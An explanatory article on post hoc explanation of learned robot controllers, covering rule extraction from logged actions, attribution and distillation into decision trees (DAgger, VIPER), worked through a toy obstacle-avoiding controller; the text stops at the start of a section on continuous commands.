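# Explaining learned robot controllers after training: rule extraction and attribution methods

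## What is being explained when a learned robot controller is explained after training?

A robot controller, or policy, is the function that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Engineers can write this function by hand, but a learned controller comes from training. It is usually a neural network, a chain of multiplications, additions and simple thresholds whose numerical settings, called weights, an algorithm has tuned until the robot performs well. The network outputs only motor commands, without reasons for them. Post hoc explanation tries to supply reasons after training, without changing the training itself. Some methods summarise the controller's behaviour as if-then rules or template sentences. Others, called attribution methods, divide credit for a command among the inputs.

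### Observations, actions and training

At every time step, a controller receives an observation, a list of numbers such as distances, speeds or joint angles, and returns an action. A rollout is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one complete run. Robots work in a closed loop, where each action changes what the robot senses next. A slightly wrong turn can therefore bring the robot into a situation that never came up in training.

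Wheeled robots give the simplest examples. In *Virtual-to-real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tai, Paolo and Liu (2017) trained a controller to convert ten range readings and a target's position into steering commands, without a map. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) use a similar design in *FlashNav*. The controller's inputs are the distances to obstacles in each direction, the distance and direction of the goal, and the robot's current velocities. For most of their robots, the outputs are a forward speed and a turn rate.

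Both groups used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. After each action, the algorithm receives a number, the reward, and adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over a run. In *FlashNav*, the reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a collision, and twice the distance gained towards the goal at every other step. On a single graphics card, a small wheeled robot's controller took an average of 16.8 seconds to first reach a 100% success rate in training.

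Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a controller for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with twelve motors. The controller takes 48 numbers as input (among them body velocity, the direction of gravity, the user's command, joint positions and the previous action) and returns twelve joint positions. The reward has nineteen terms, including one with a weight of 10 for a regular gait and one with a penalty weight of 100 for running a joint to its limit. Training ran 4,096 simulated environments at once and took about three hours. The controller then worked on the real robot with no further training. When the experimenters kicked the robot three times, harder each time, it stumbled but did not fall.

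Imitation learning uses no reward. A person demonstrates the task, and the algorithm trains the network to output the person's action in each recorded state. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates a problem with this method using a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can match the demonstrations very well by braking when the light is on, but it then drives badly on the road because the light stays off until the car brakes.

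Developers often combine learning from demonstrations with reinforcement learning. *Physical AI* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a later stage that improves a policy trained on demonstrations. It considers this stage worth adding only where the existing policy falls short, because trial and error on physical robots is slow, wears out equipment and carries safety risks.

### The toy controller and its network

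A much smaller controller will serve as the running example. A wheeled robot senses the distance d to an obstacle ahead, in metres from 0 to 2, and the bearing b of its goal, in radians, positive to the left. Its turn rate w, also positive to the left, is

w = b + 2·max(0, 1 − d)

The first term steers the robot towards its goal. The second is zero when the obstacle is at least 1 m away and grows as it comes closer, making the robot swerve left. With the goal at b = 0.3, w is 0.3 when the obstacle is 1.5 m away, and 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5, a hard left, when it is 0.4 m away. The terms can also cancel. With the goal to the right at b = −1 and the obstacle at 0.5 m, w is 0 and the robot momentarily does not turn.

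A network with two layers computes this function exactly. The first layer has three units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero:

- h₁ = max(0, 1 − d)
- h₂ = max(0, b)
- h₃ = max(0, −b)

The second layer outputs w = 2h₁ + h₂ − h₃. Since h₂ − h₃ always equals b, this simplifies to the formula above. Two units are needed to represent the bearing because a single unit would lose the bearing's sign.

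A patient reader can work out what the robot does from this network's thirteen weights and constants, six of which are zero. Other weights would produce exactly the same behaviour, for example if h₁ were computed as max(0, 2 − 2d) and given a weight of 1 in the second layer. The Go1 controller, with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, has about 191,000 weights and constants, and none of its units has a label such as "obstacle near". Hickling, Zenati and colleagues (2022) note in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* that the engineers who build such networks understand the mathematics, but that without further analysis this gives too little insight into how a network will reach a decision. The reward function shows what training favoured, but not which of the 48 inputs produce the recovery step after a kick.

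### One action, the whole policy, or the training

*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a person teaching a robot arm to put together a chair. After several demonstrations, the teacher does not know whether the arm has learned to insert the chair legs or will break them. Watching more runs answers part of this question. To learn the rest, the teacher could ask for an explanation, but "explain the robot" can mean several different things.

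A local explanation covers one action, such as why the robot just turned left, while a global explanation covers the whole policy, such as the conditions under which the robot turns left. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and adds an intermediate target, a particular sequence of interactions with the environment. An explanation can be both local and global. A decision tree that imitates a controller describes the whole policy, and the path through the tree for one state explains one action. Saulières classifies such trees as explanations of the policy, while Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in another survey with the same title, classify them as explanations of single actions.

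Milani and colleagues also treat explanations of how training produced the behaviour as a separate category. For example, in *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) estimate how a robot controller's expected success would change if one demonstration had counted for more or less in training. They record rollouts and mark each as a success (+1) or a failure (−1). For every action in a rollout, they compute how strongly each step of the demonstration pushed the network towards that action, then average these influences, weighted by the marks. A demonstration that mostly promoted actions in failed rollouts gets a low score. On a simulated benchmark, training on less than a third of the data, chosen by these scores, was enough for state-of-the-art performance.

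That result helps someone who wants to collect better data, but it does not identify the sensor reading that made the robot turn. Even a perfect account of the turn would leave open which demonstration led to it. Rules and attributions explain how the trained controller maps observations to actions, regardless of how it learned that mapping.

### Explaining afterwards or building a readable controller

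Some researchers avoid the problem by making the controller readable from the start, for instance as a small set of rules or an equation. Of the works on interpretable policies in Saulières's survey, 54 build the readable policy directly and 34 fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates an opaque policy. Other controllers are only partly readable. *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (2026), for example, builds intermediate variables that people can understand into the architecture of a navigation controller.

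Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that only readable models are acceptable for high-stakes decisions. Rudin reasons that a post hoc explanation that matched the original model completely would be the original model, so nobody would need the opaque version. Any real explanation is therefore wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Rudin also denies that readable models must perform worse, at least for structured data with meaningful features. The evidence comes from criminal justice, healthcare, power grids and credit, and it is unclear how far it applies to a network that drives twelve leg motors fifty times a second.

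Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, counter that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same testing as any post hoc explanation. Their examples come from natural language processing (NLP), but the point is general. They cite attention mechanisms, which display how much weight a network puts on each part of its input. Researchers took these displays for built-in explanations until later work cast doubt on them. Many robots already run on opaque controllers that work, and for those a post hoc method is the only option short of retraining.

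### What the methods need

Explanation methods differ in how much access to the controller they require. The least demanding methods need only logged behaviour, meaning the observations and actions from a set of rollouts. Such methods can fill in rule templates, which are fixed sentences with slots for conditions and actions. But logs contain only the situations the robot encountered, and if two inputs always rise and fall together in them, no analysis of the logs can show which one the controller responds to.

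Querying the controller removes part of that limit, because an analyst can construct an observation and record the controller's action. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines this as black-box access. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, use both levels of access to extract rules. They run the controller to collect rollouts, group the visited states into clusters, add random noise to the cluster centres and query the controller for its action in each resulting state.

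Integrated gradients, an attribution method, also requires gradients, which are the rates at which the output changes when each input changes slightly. White-box access provides these, along with the weights and internal activations. Someone who can only send queries can approximate a gradient by changing each input slightly in turn, which takes one extra query per input. The toy controller has two inputs, so it needs only two extra queries, but a camera image needs far more. *CUPID* requires more access than integrated gradients because it uses the training demonstrations together with the weights.

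### Fidelity, coverage and faithfulness

Fidelity is how often a surrogate or rule set chooses the same action as the controller on a given set of states. When actions are continuous, like a turn rate, exact matches are rare, so researchers measure the size of the disagreement instead. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, for example, use the mean squared error. Coverage is the share of states to which at least one extracted rule applies. Faithfulness is whether an explanation reflects what determines the controller's output. Researchers test it by changing inputs or internal states and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

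Rules extracted from a controller can match its actions and still name the wrong object. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot arm makes coffee, and the cup stands next to a bowl in every demonstration. The arm may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl, and it still grasps the cup every time. Suppose an analyst records 1,000 states from this arm and extracts two rules, "reach left when the cup is to the left" and "reach right when the cup is to the right". If the rules apply to 900 of the states and match the arm's action in all 900, their coverage is 90% and their fidelity on the covered states is 100%. But if someone then moves the bowl and leaves the cup where it was, the arm goes to the wrong place, because it was following the bowl. A single rule about the bowl, "reach left when the bowl is to the left", would be faithful in the states it covers, but would cover perhaps 45%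 of them.

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still name an input the model never uses. In its example, two inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The model outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0, so they agree on every case that can occur.

The same researchers tested how this affects people. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and an explanation that left out both but still matched 98.2% of the model's predictions. Of the law students who saw the model itself, 9.1% said they would trust it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw only the explanation. The 41 participants were split among four versions, so each percentage is based on about ten people, but the gap is very wide.

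Fidelity also depends on which states it is measured on. de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a simulated driving study in which one network received the car's past positions and another did not. The network with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). A surrogate imitates a controller much as these networks imitated a human driver, so high fidelity on recorded states is weak evidence of fidelity on states that the recordings lack. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues therefore report fidelity separately from performance, which is how well the surrogate does the task when it controls the system itself.

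Faithfulness is the hardest of these to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. The remaining tests are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and considers faithfulness an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be faithful everywhere, and propose assessing how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and region of inputs. For a robot, that could mean trusting an explanation on open floor but not beside a wall.

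## How are logged actions turned into rules and sentences?

The most direct way to find rules for a controller is to record what it does and look for the conditions under which it takes each action. The table below logs the toy controller's actions in ten states. Turn rates above 0.3 count as "left", those below −0.3 as "right", and the rest as "straight".

| State | Obstacle distance d (m) | Goal bearing b (rad) | Turn rate w | Action |
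|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | left |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.5 | left |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | left |
| 4 | 0.95 | −0.5 | −0.4 | right |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | left |
| 6 | 1.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 | right |
| 7 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | straight |
| 8 | 1.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | right |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | left |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | straight |

The rule "if the obstacle is nearer than 1 m, turn left" applies to five states in the log and matches the robot's action in four of them. It also accounts for four of the five left turns in the log.

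The exception is state 4. At 0.95 m, the obstacle adds only 0.1 to the turn rate, while the goal on the right contributes −0.5, so the robot turns right. The rule treats an obstacle at 0.95 m like one at 0.5 m, but in the network the swerve grows as the obstacle gets closer. The rule misses the left turn in state 5, which the robot makes because the goal is well to the left, not because of the obstacle.

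### Autonomous Policy Explanation

In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) automated this search and let people ask questions about the result. Their method, Autonomous Policy Explanation, works from recorded behaviour, so it does not depend on the type of controller. They applied it to hand-written conditional logic and to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, with and without neural networks.

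For the toy controller, the method goes as follows:

1. Run the controller and log each state with its action, as in the table above.
2. Apply predicates, which are yes-or-no statements computed from the sensor values. Here they are "obstacle near" (d below 1), "goal left" (b above 0.3) and "goal right" (b below −0.3). Each state becomes a string of three digits, so state 1 is 100 and state 4 is 101.
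3. Match the user's question to a query template. "When do you turn left?" fits the template "When do you do A?", with A set to "turn left".
4. Find the states concerned. The left turns happened in 100 (four times) and 010 (once). The other actions happened in 101, 001 and 000.
5. Find the shortest logical expression that is true for the first group and false for the second.
6. Put the expression into an answer template, replacing each predicate with its phrase.

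The fifth step uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a method from the 1950s for simplifying logical formulas. It compares strings that differ in a single digit. If both belong to the group, that digit makes no difference, so the algorithm drops it. The string 110 (obstacle near, goal left) never occurs in the log, so the algorithm may include it in the group or leave it out. Counting it as a left turn allows 100 and 110 to merge into "obstacle near and goal not right". The strings with "goal left" also merge into that one predicate. The answer is then "I turn left when the goal is to the left, or when an obstacle is near and the goal is not to the right."

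This sentence fits all ten states, including the exception, but it is wrong for some others. With an obstacle at 0.95 m and the goal straight ahead, it implies a left turn, but w is 0.1 and the robot does not turn left. With an obstacle at 0.5 m and the goal at b = −0.5, it implies no left turn, but w is 0.5 and the robot does turn left. If the analyst instead counts missing combinations as non-left, the answer no longer covers a near obstacle with the goal on the left, where the robot always turns left.

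*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) adapts the method to teams of robots and describes two further kinds of question. For "Why don't you do A in this state?", the algorithm looks for the shortest expression that separates the state in question from the states where A occurs. If the question were why the toy robot did not turn left in state 4, the answer would be "because the goal is to the right". For "What do you do when C holds?", the algorithm collects the actions from all states that satisfy C and, without any minimisation, lists them or names the most frequent one.

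### Why the cost grows exponentially

A condition can require each predicate to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so n predicates give 3ⁿ possible conditions. That is 27 for the toy controller and about 3.5 billion for twenty predicates. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm may have to build a large share of them before choosing the shortest combination, and that choice is also a hard problem. Boggess and colleagues give a worst-case bound that grows as 3ⁿ/ln n.

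In the experiments, computation time rose sharply with the number of robots. In a simulated search-and-rescue task with a drone and two ground vehicles, each with six predicates (18 in all), the program answered a "when" question in 72 milliseconds on a laptop. With four robots, it had not finished after an hour.

The researchers solved this by discarding predicates irrelevant to the question. Rescuing the victim takes the drone and one ground vehicle, so for a question about the rescue they kept only the predicates about the victim. That left six of the 18 predicates and 729 possible conditions. Answers then took 1.2 milliseconds for three robots and 31 milliseconds for four. A warehouse task with 19 robots took about four seconds.

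Filtering also changed the explanations of the team's behavior. Without it, the drone's rescue was explained by detecting the victim while the first ground vehicle was not detecting a fire, or not detecting an obstacle. Those conditions separated the logged rescues from the other states, but they have no obvious connection to rescuing anyone. With the filter, the explanations included the cooperation between the drone and a ground vehicle. However, the filter worked because the researchers had specified which robots must cooperate, so the cooperation in the explanations came partly from their own knowledge rather than from the program's analysis of the policy.

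*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) adapts the method to robots that act independently, without a shared clock, so the log does not always show which of two tasks came first. It still uses Quine–McCluskey and templates, but its answers separate what "must" be done before a task from what "may" need to be done. For nine robots with seven search-and-rescue tasks, the answer contained nine certain conditions and two uncertain ones. Applying the older method to each robot and pooling the results gave 54 conditions. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, the new method's answer contained 153 conditions, all uncertain, which is too many to use in a sentence.

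### Predicates and thresholds

An extracted rule can use only the predicates that someone has supplied. If the analyst of the toy controller provides "goal left" and "goal right" but nothing about obstacles, states 1, 2, 3 and 9 look the same as states 7 and 10, and no rule can explain why the robot turned left in the first four and drove straight in the other two. No rule about the coffee-making arm could refer to the bowl unless someone had defined a predicate for it.

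Changing the method that learns the rules does not remove the dependence on user-defined predicates. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) replace Boolean minimisation with a program that starts from such predicates and searches for logical rules consistent with recorded examples. These rules can be more expressive than strings of yes-or-no values. Veronese and colleagues also measure how well the rules agree with the agent's behaviour, separately for each action.

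Thresholds matter as much as the choice of predicates. If "near" means closer than 0.9 m instead of 1 m, state 4 no longer counts as near, and the rule "obstacle near, so turn left" is right in all four cases where it applies. It still accounts for four of the five left turns, so it fits the log better. But the network starts to swerve at 1 m, and nothing in it changes at 0.9 m. A reader could easily take the new rule to mean that the robot ignores obstacles until they are 0.9 m away.

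Action labels also depend on thresholds. If only turn rates above 0.6 count as "left", the original rule is right in two of its five cases, even though the controller and the log have not changed.

### From sentences back to rules

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares Autonomous Policy Explanation with its own method and tests both by turning their sentences into rules that can run as a controller. The experiments used four simulators and no physical robot. Three were standard tasks from the Gymnasium library: balancing a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), rocking a weak car back and forth to get it up a hill (MountainCar), and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). In the fourth, from the telecom company Ericsson, the controller tilts the antennas of seven base stations one degree at a time to improve coverage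 and signal quality for 10,000 users.

On CartPole and MountainCar, the older method produced no explanation. MountainCar's controller receives only the car's position and velocity, so two yes-or-no predicates give four combinations. If the controller has pushed left at least once in each of them, the shortest description of when it pushes left is "always", so there is no condition to report. The same happens with the toy log if "obstacle near" is the only predicate. The robot turned left four times with the obstacle near and once with it far away, so the method finds no condition, even though the pattern is easy to see. The method fails in these cases because it counts a combination equally whether it occurred once or a thousand times.

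Terra and colleagues therefore use frequencies. A language model translates the user's question into a database query, which retrieves the matching states from the log. The program converts each sensor value into a level such as "low", "medium" or "high" and groups similar states with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Within each cluster, it selects combinations of levels, starting with the most common, until they cover a set share of the states (70% in the later experiments). If all the selected combinations have the same level for a predicate, that level becomes part of the cluster's condition. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of predicates, not exponentially.

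A template joins the conditions with "or" to form a sentence. The researchers also tried three language models for this step, but the models left out some of the data and made mistakes in presenting the rest. The template's sentences are accurate but long. For example, the program's explanation of when it tilts an antenna upwards begins with a condition on five measurements, marked with a frequency of 19%. The next condition has a frequency of 4%, and several more follow.

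To convert the sentences into rules, the program gives every pair of condition and action a weight. The best of the four formulas tested takes the states that meet the condition and uses the share in which the controller took that action. In the toy log, "obstacle near" would get a weight of 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, so the program would choose left. If a state meets none of the conditions, the program uses the rule whose condition is closest to that state.

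#### Thresholds chosen from the data

The program can also choose thresholds itself. For each sensor value, it trains a small decision tree to predict the action from that value alone, then uses the tree's split points as thresholds. (The next section covers trees that imitate the whole controller.) On the toy log, a tree with one split on distance would divide the states at 0.875 m, halfway between states 9 and 4. The rule "nearer than 0.875 m, so turn left" is right in four of four cases. With the median distance, 1.075 m, as the threshold, the rule would be right in four of five.

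The difference was much larger in some of the real tests. With the same data and clustering method, accuracy (fidelity on the logged states) on MountainCar was 82% with thresholds from trees and 68% with medians. It was 49% against 34% on LunarLander and 78% against 67% on the antenna task. On CartPole, accuracy was nearly the same (74% against 72%).

Thresholds that fit the data may differ from the ones readers have in mind. Terra and colleagues give the example of an expert who calls a signal-to-noise ratio above 13 decibels "high". If many logged states lie close to 13, a threshold of 10 may separate the controller's actions better. With that threshold, the sentence "I do this when the signal quality is high" describes the controller more accurately, but the expert will misunderstand it unless the program states the number.

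#### Fidelity and reward

Using more than two levels per predicate raised fidelity, up to a point. Besides accuracy, the researchers report the F1 score, which combines how often the rules are right when they choose an action with the share of that action's cases they find. For the toy rule, both figures for "left" are 80%, so the F1 score is also 80%. The MountainCar scores in the last column come from running the rules as the controller. A score of −100 means failure, and values closer to zero are better.

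| Levels per predicate | Accuracy, all four tasks (%) | F1, all four tasks (%) | Accuracy, MountainCar (%) | F1, MountainCar (%) | Score, MountainCar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.7 | 59.1 | 87.9 | 60.9 | −69.7 |
| 3 | 78.5 | 70.4 | 90.0 | 77.5 | −69.9 |
| 4 | 76.8 | 69.9 | 88.2 | 76.4 | −69.8 |
| 5 | 80.2 | 75.1 | 91.6 | 86.9 | −68.8 |
| 6 | 79.8 | 75.1 | 90.5 | 86.2 | −81.7 |
| 7 | 79.4 | 74.3 | 89.0 | 84.5 | −87.5 |

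With two levels, the MountainCar rules match 88% of the controller's actions but have an F1 score of 61%, as expected if they handle common actions well and rare ones badly. Going from five levels to six lowers accuracy by about one point and score by 13 points. The car does better with two levels than with six, even though the two-level rules are less accurate.

In a comparison limited to two levels, the older method, Autonomous Policy Explanation, had a higher F1 score than the clustering method on both tasks where it produced rules, with 35% against 29% on LunarLander and 60% against 52% on the antenna task. However, it needed about 57 conditions on LunarLander, compared with 24 for the clustering method. The clustering method's main advantages are that it always returns an answer and can use more levels without the exponential growth in computation.

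On the antenna task, the rules with the highest fidelity were not the ones that worked best:

| Controller | Accuracy (%) | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Original neural network | – | 0.554 |
| Clustering, two levels | 70.4 | 0.544 |
| Autonomous Policy Explanation, two levels | 72.0 | 0.527 |
| Clustering, six levels, thresholds tuned for F1 | 80.2 | 0.505 |

The two-level clustering rules differed from the network on three in ten logged actions but still earned 98% of its reward. Presumably many of these differences were harmless, because a one-degree change in antenna tilt often has little effect. An operator could use these rules to replace the network, but the six-level rules are better for understanding what it does.

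Mistakes matter more in CartPole, because a wrong push tilts the pole further and the next decision starts from a worse position. Averaged over the settings in the first comparison, the rules matched 73% of the controller's actions but reached only 17% of the best score recorded for the task. Terra and colleagues attribute the poor results on CartPole and LunarLander to mistakes in a few critical states, and conclude that such tasks still need a more complex model. Running the rules is a useful check that earlier work with templates usually lacked, but the antenna results show that a good reward is not evidence that the rules describe the network.

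### Describing the network instead of the log

All of these methods depend on which states were logged. *Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) instead answers similar questions by analysing the network itself. The program divides the possible inputs into boxes, each defined by a range for every sensor value. It passes each box's ranges through the network layer by layer to get a range that is certain to contain every output for that box. If the output range overlaps with the behaviour in question, the program splits the box and repeats the calculation on the parts. It then searches for predicates that describe the boxes it has kept.

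In the toy controller, when d is from 0.9 to 1 and b is from −0.1 to 0.1, the obstacle term lies between 0 and 0.2, so w lies between −0.1 and 0.3. The robot therefore never turns left in this box, even though the obstacle is near. In the box with d from 0 to 0.5 and b from −0.6 to 0, w lies between 0.4 and 2, so the robot always turns left, even when the goal is to the right. Both facts contradict the sentence that fitted all ten logged states.

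The answers cover every situation in which the behaviour occurs, but may also include some in which it does not. Users can ask for more abstract or more detailed descriptions, and can add the word "usually" to get an answer based on random samples, without that guarantee. When no predicate fits a box, the program can print the box's numerical ranges. Bayani and Mitsch demonstrated the method on a learned controller for a double pendulum and on a model of processor usage. The method requires white-box access, and the wording of its answers depends on the predicates supplied, including what counts as "high" or "low".

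### Templates that report the robot's own reasons

A template can also draw on the calculation that selected the action. Korpan, Epstein and colleagues (2017) did this in *WHY* for SemaFORR, a hand-built navigation program that learns a rough model of a building as the robot travels. SemaFORR first applies a few fixed rules, such as a veto on moves that end too close to an obstacle. If these rules do not select an action, small procedures called Advisors, each representing one aim, score every remaining action from 0 to 10. The robot takes the action with the highest total.

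The researchers work through an example with four Advisors and four actions, the fourth of which is a long move forward:

| Advisor's aim | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Relative support for action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.49 |
| Stay far from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Use well-travelled areas | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −0.34 |
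| Go somewhere unfamiliar | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 | |

The last column shows each Advisor's support for action 4, which is its score for that action minus its average score, divided by the standard deviation of its scores. WHY translates these values into phrases. For example, support between 0.75 and 1.5 becomes "want", and anything higher becomes "really want". WHY leaves out Advisors whose support is close to zero. In the resulting sentence, the robot moves forward to get close to the target, even though it does not want to go where it has already been.

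These reasons come from scores the program used, whereas Autonomous Policy Explanation infers conditions from behaviour. But the sentence omits the Advisor that settled the choice, the one for staying far from obstacles, because its value of 0.71 falls just short of the cutoff. Without that Advisor, actions 3 and 4 would tie at 12 points each, and SemaFORR would pick between them at random. This omission illustrates Jacovi and Goldberg's point that explanations built into a system need testing like any others.

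Korpan and colleagues chose the cutoffs by judgement after looking through thousands of decisions, and they call the resulting phrases ad hoc. On a simulated office floor of 60 by 90 metres, the robot travelled to 230 destinations and made 107,902 decisions. WHY took about 2.5 milliseconds per explanation and produced about 156,000 different wordings. By WHY's measure, the Advisors conflicted in 67% of the decisions that depended on their scores.

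The researchers suggest that SemaFORR and WHY could also run alongside a different controller, explaining its actions with whichever Advisors support them. WHY's explanations are informative because the Advisors they cite help choose the action, which would no longer be true with a neural controller. If the network turned left to move towards the goal, and an Advisor for avoiding obstacles also favoured turning left, the sentence would still mention obstacles.

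## How closely can a decision tree or formula stand in for the neural controller?

An analyst can train a single readable model to imitate the whole controller instead of extracting rules one question at a time. In this method, called distillation, the analyst records the neural network's action in each of a set of states, then uses a standard learning algorithm to fit the readable model, or surrogate, to those examples. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, in which each internal node compares one input with a threshold and each leaf gives an action. It can also be a formula, or a tree with a formula in every leaf.

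### A tree for the toy controller

CART, the usual algorithm for growing trees, tries many thresholds on every input, keeps the split that best separates the actions, and then does the same within each half. On the toy controller's ten logged states, it produces a tree with four leaves:

- If b is below −0.25, turn right (states 4, 6 and 8).
- Otherwise, if d is below 1.15 m, turn left (states 1, 2, 3 and 9).
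- Otherwise, if b is above 0.3, turn left (state 5).
- Otherwise, go straight (states 7 and 10).

The tree matches the controller in all ten states, but its last split is arbitrary. Splitting on distance at 1.55 m would separate state 5 from states 7 and 10 just as well. That tree would have the same fidelity on the log, but it would attribute the left turn in state 5 to an obstacle 1.5 m away, which the controller ignores.

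Trees also have trouble when a decision depends on two inputs together. When an obstacle is nearer than 1 m, the toy controller turns left whenever b is greater than 2d − 1.7. This boundary is a sloping line on a plot of b against d, but a split on one input can only draw a horizontal or vertical line. The tree has to approximate the slope with a staircase, and every step needs another leaf.

### Why plain imitation fails

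Suppose the obstacle is at 0.6 m and the goal is slightly to the right, at b = −0.3. The controller turns left (w = 0.5), but the tree turns right. If the right turn takes the robot to within 0.3 m of the obstacle, a second mistake is more likely than the first was, because the log contains no training examples of that situation.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, cite a bound on how much worse the surrogate can perform than the controller. If a run lasts T steps, each step has a cost of at most 1, and the surrogate disagrees with the controller in a fraction ε of the states that the controller visits, then the surrogate's total cost can exceed the controller's by up to T²ε. Roughly, there are Tε mistakes per run, and each can spoil up to T remaining steps. With 1% disagreement and 100 steps, there is one mistake per run,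 and it can spoil up to all 100 steps.

The standard remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It runs the surrogate, has the original controller label every state the surrogate reaches, adds these examples to the training data, and refits the surrogate. This requires black-box access to the controller. Dataset aggregation can greatly improve performance, as Li and colleagues found when they compared small trees trained with and without it on a version of the video game Pong. The two trees matched the network's actions about equally often, but the tree trained with aggregation scored 21.0, the maximum, while the other scored −7.6.

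### VIPER

DAgger treats all mistakes alike, although a wrong turn on open floor matters much less than one beside a wall. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, addressed this with an algorithm called VIPER. It uses the controller's Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect if the robot takes action a in state s and follows the neural controller from then on. V(s) is the same quantity when the first action is also the controller's own. The weight of a state is the cost of the worst possible action there:

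weight(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

For the toy robot, Q on open floor might be 9.2 for going straight, 9.1 for left and 9.0 for right, giving a weight of 0.2. With an obstacle at 0.5 m, Q might be 8 for left, −4 for right and −10 for straight. The weight is then 18, so this state counts 90 times as much as the first.

VIPER then works as follows:

1. Run the current policy several times. In the first round this is the neural controller, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
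2. Label every visited state with the neural controller's action and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the data, choosing states with probability proportional to their weights.
4. Fit a tree to this set with CART.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, return the tree that does best in validation.

Some training methods produce no Q-function. In that case, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the controller assigns to each action.

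In Pong, where the input was seven numbers describing the ball and paddle, 80 rounds of ten games each produced a 769-node tree with a perfect score. The smallest tree with a perfect score from plain DAgger had 7,967 nodes. Balancing a pole on a cart took three nodes, a single test with two outcomes. For the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the tree needed 9,757 nodes and earned 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189.

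Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could verify, whether or not people could read them. For a simplified Pong, they extracted a 31-node tree that never lost in 50 test games. But a theorem prover found that the tree can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle oscillates and may miss it. After a small repair, the prover showed that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not fail in the case the prover found, so the distillation introduced the flaw. The proof applies to the repaired tree, not the network.

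VIPER's weighting can also favor a policy that performs well but describes the controller poorly, as an example from the same paper shows. A long corridor has a large reward behind a door near its left end and a slightly smaller reward at its right end. The controller walks left and takes the door. A policy that always walks left agrees with the controller in every state but one, but it misses the door and earns nothing. A policy that always walks right earns nearly the full reward, although it disagrees with the controller in almost every state. Under the loss behind VIPER, the second policy is the better copy.

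Li and colleagues raised a related objection in 2021. VIPER adds some states during training that the network would never reach, and these still influence the shape of the tree. Their method trains only on states from the network's runs. It penalizes each action by the amount by which Q(s, a) falls short of V(s), so a slightly worse action is penalized less than a disastrous one. It can also add a further penalty whenever the tree disagrees with the network. In Pong, its trees scored about as well as VIPER's and visited states much more like the network's. The gap was 0.09, compared with 0.34 for VIPER, on a measure that is zero when the two distributions of states are the same.

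### Continuous commands

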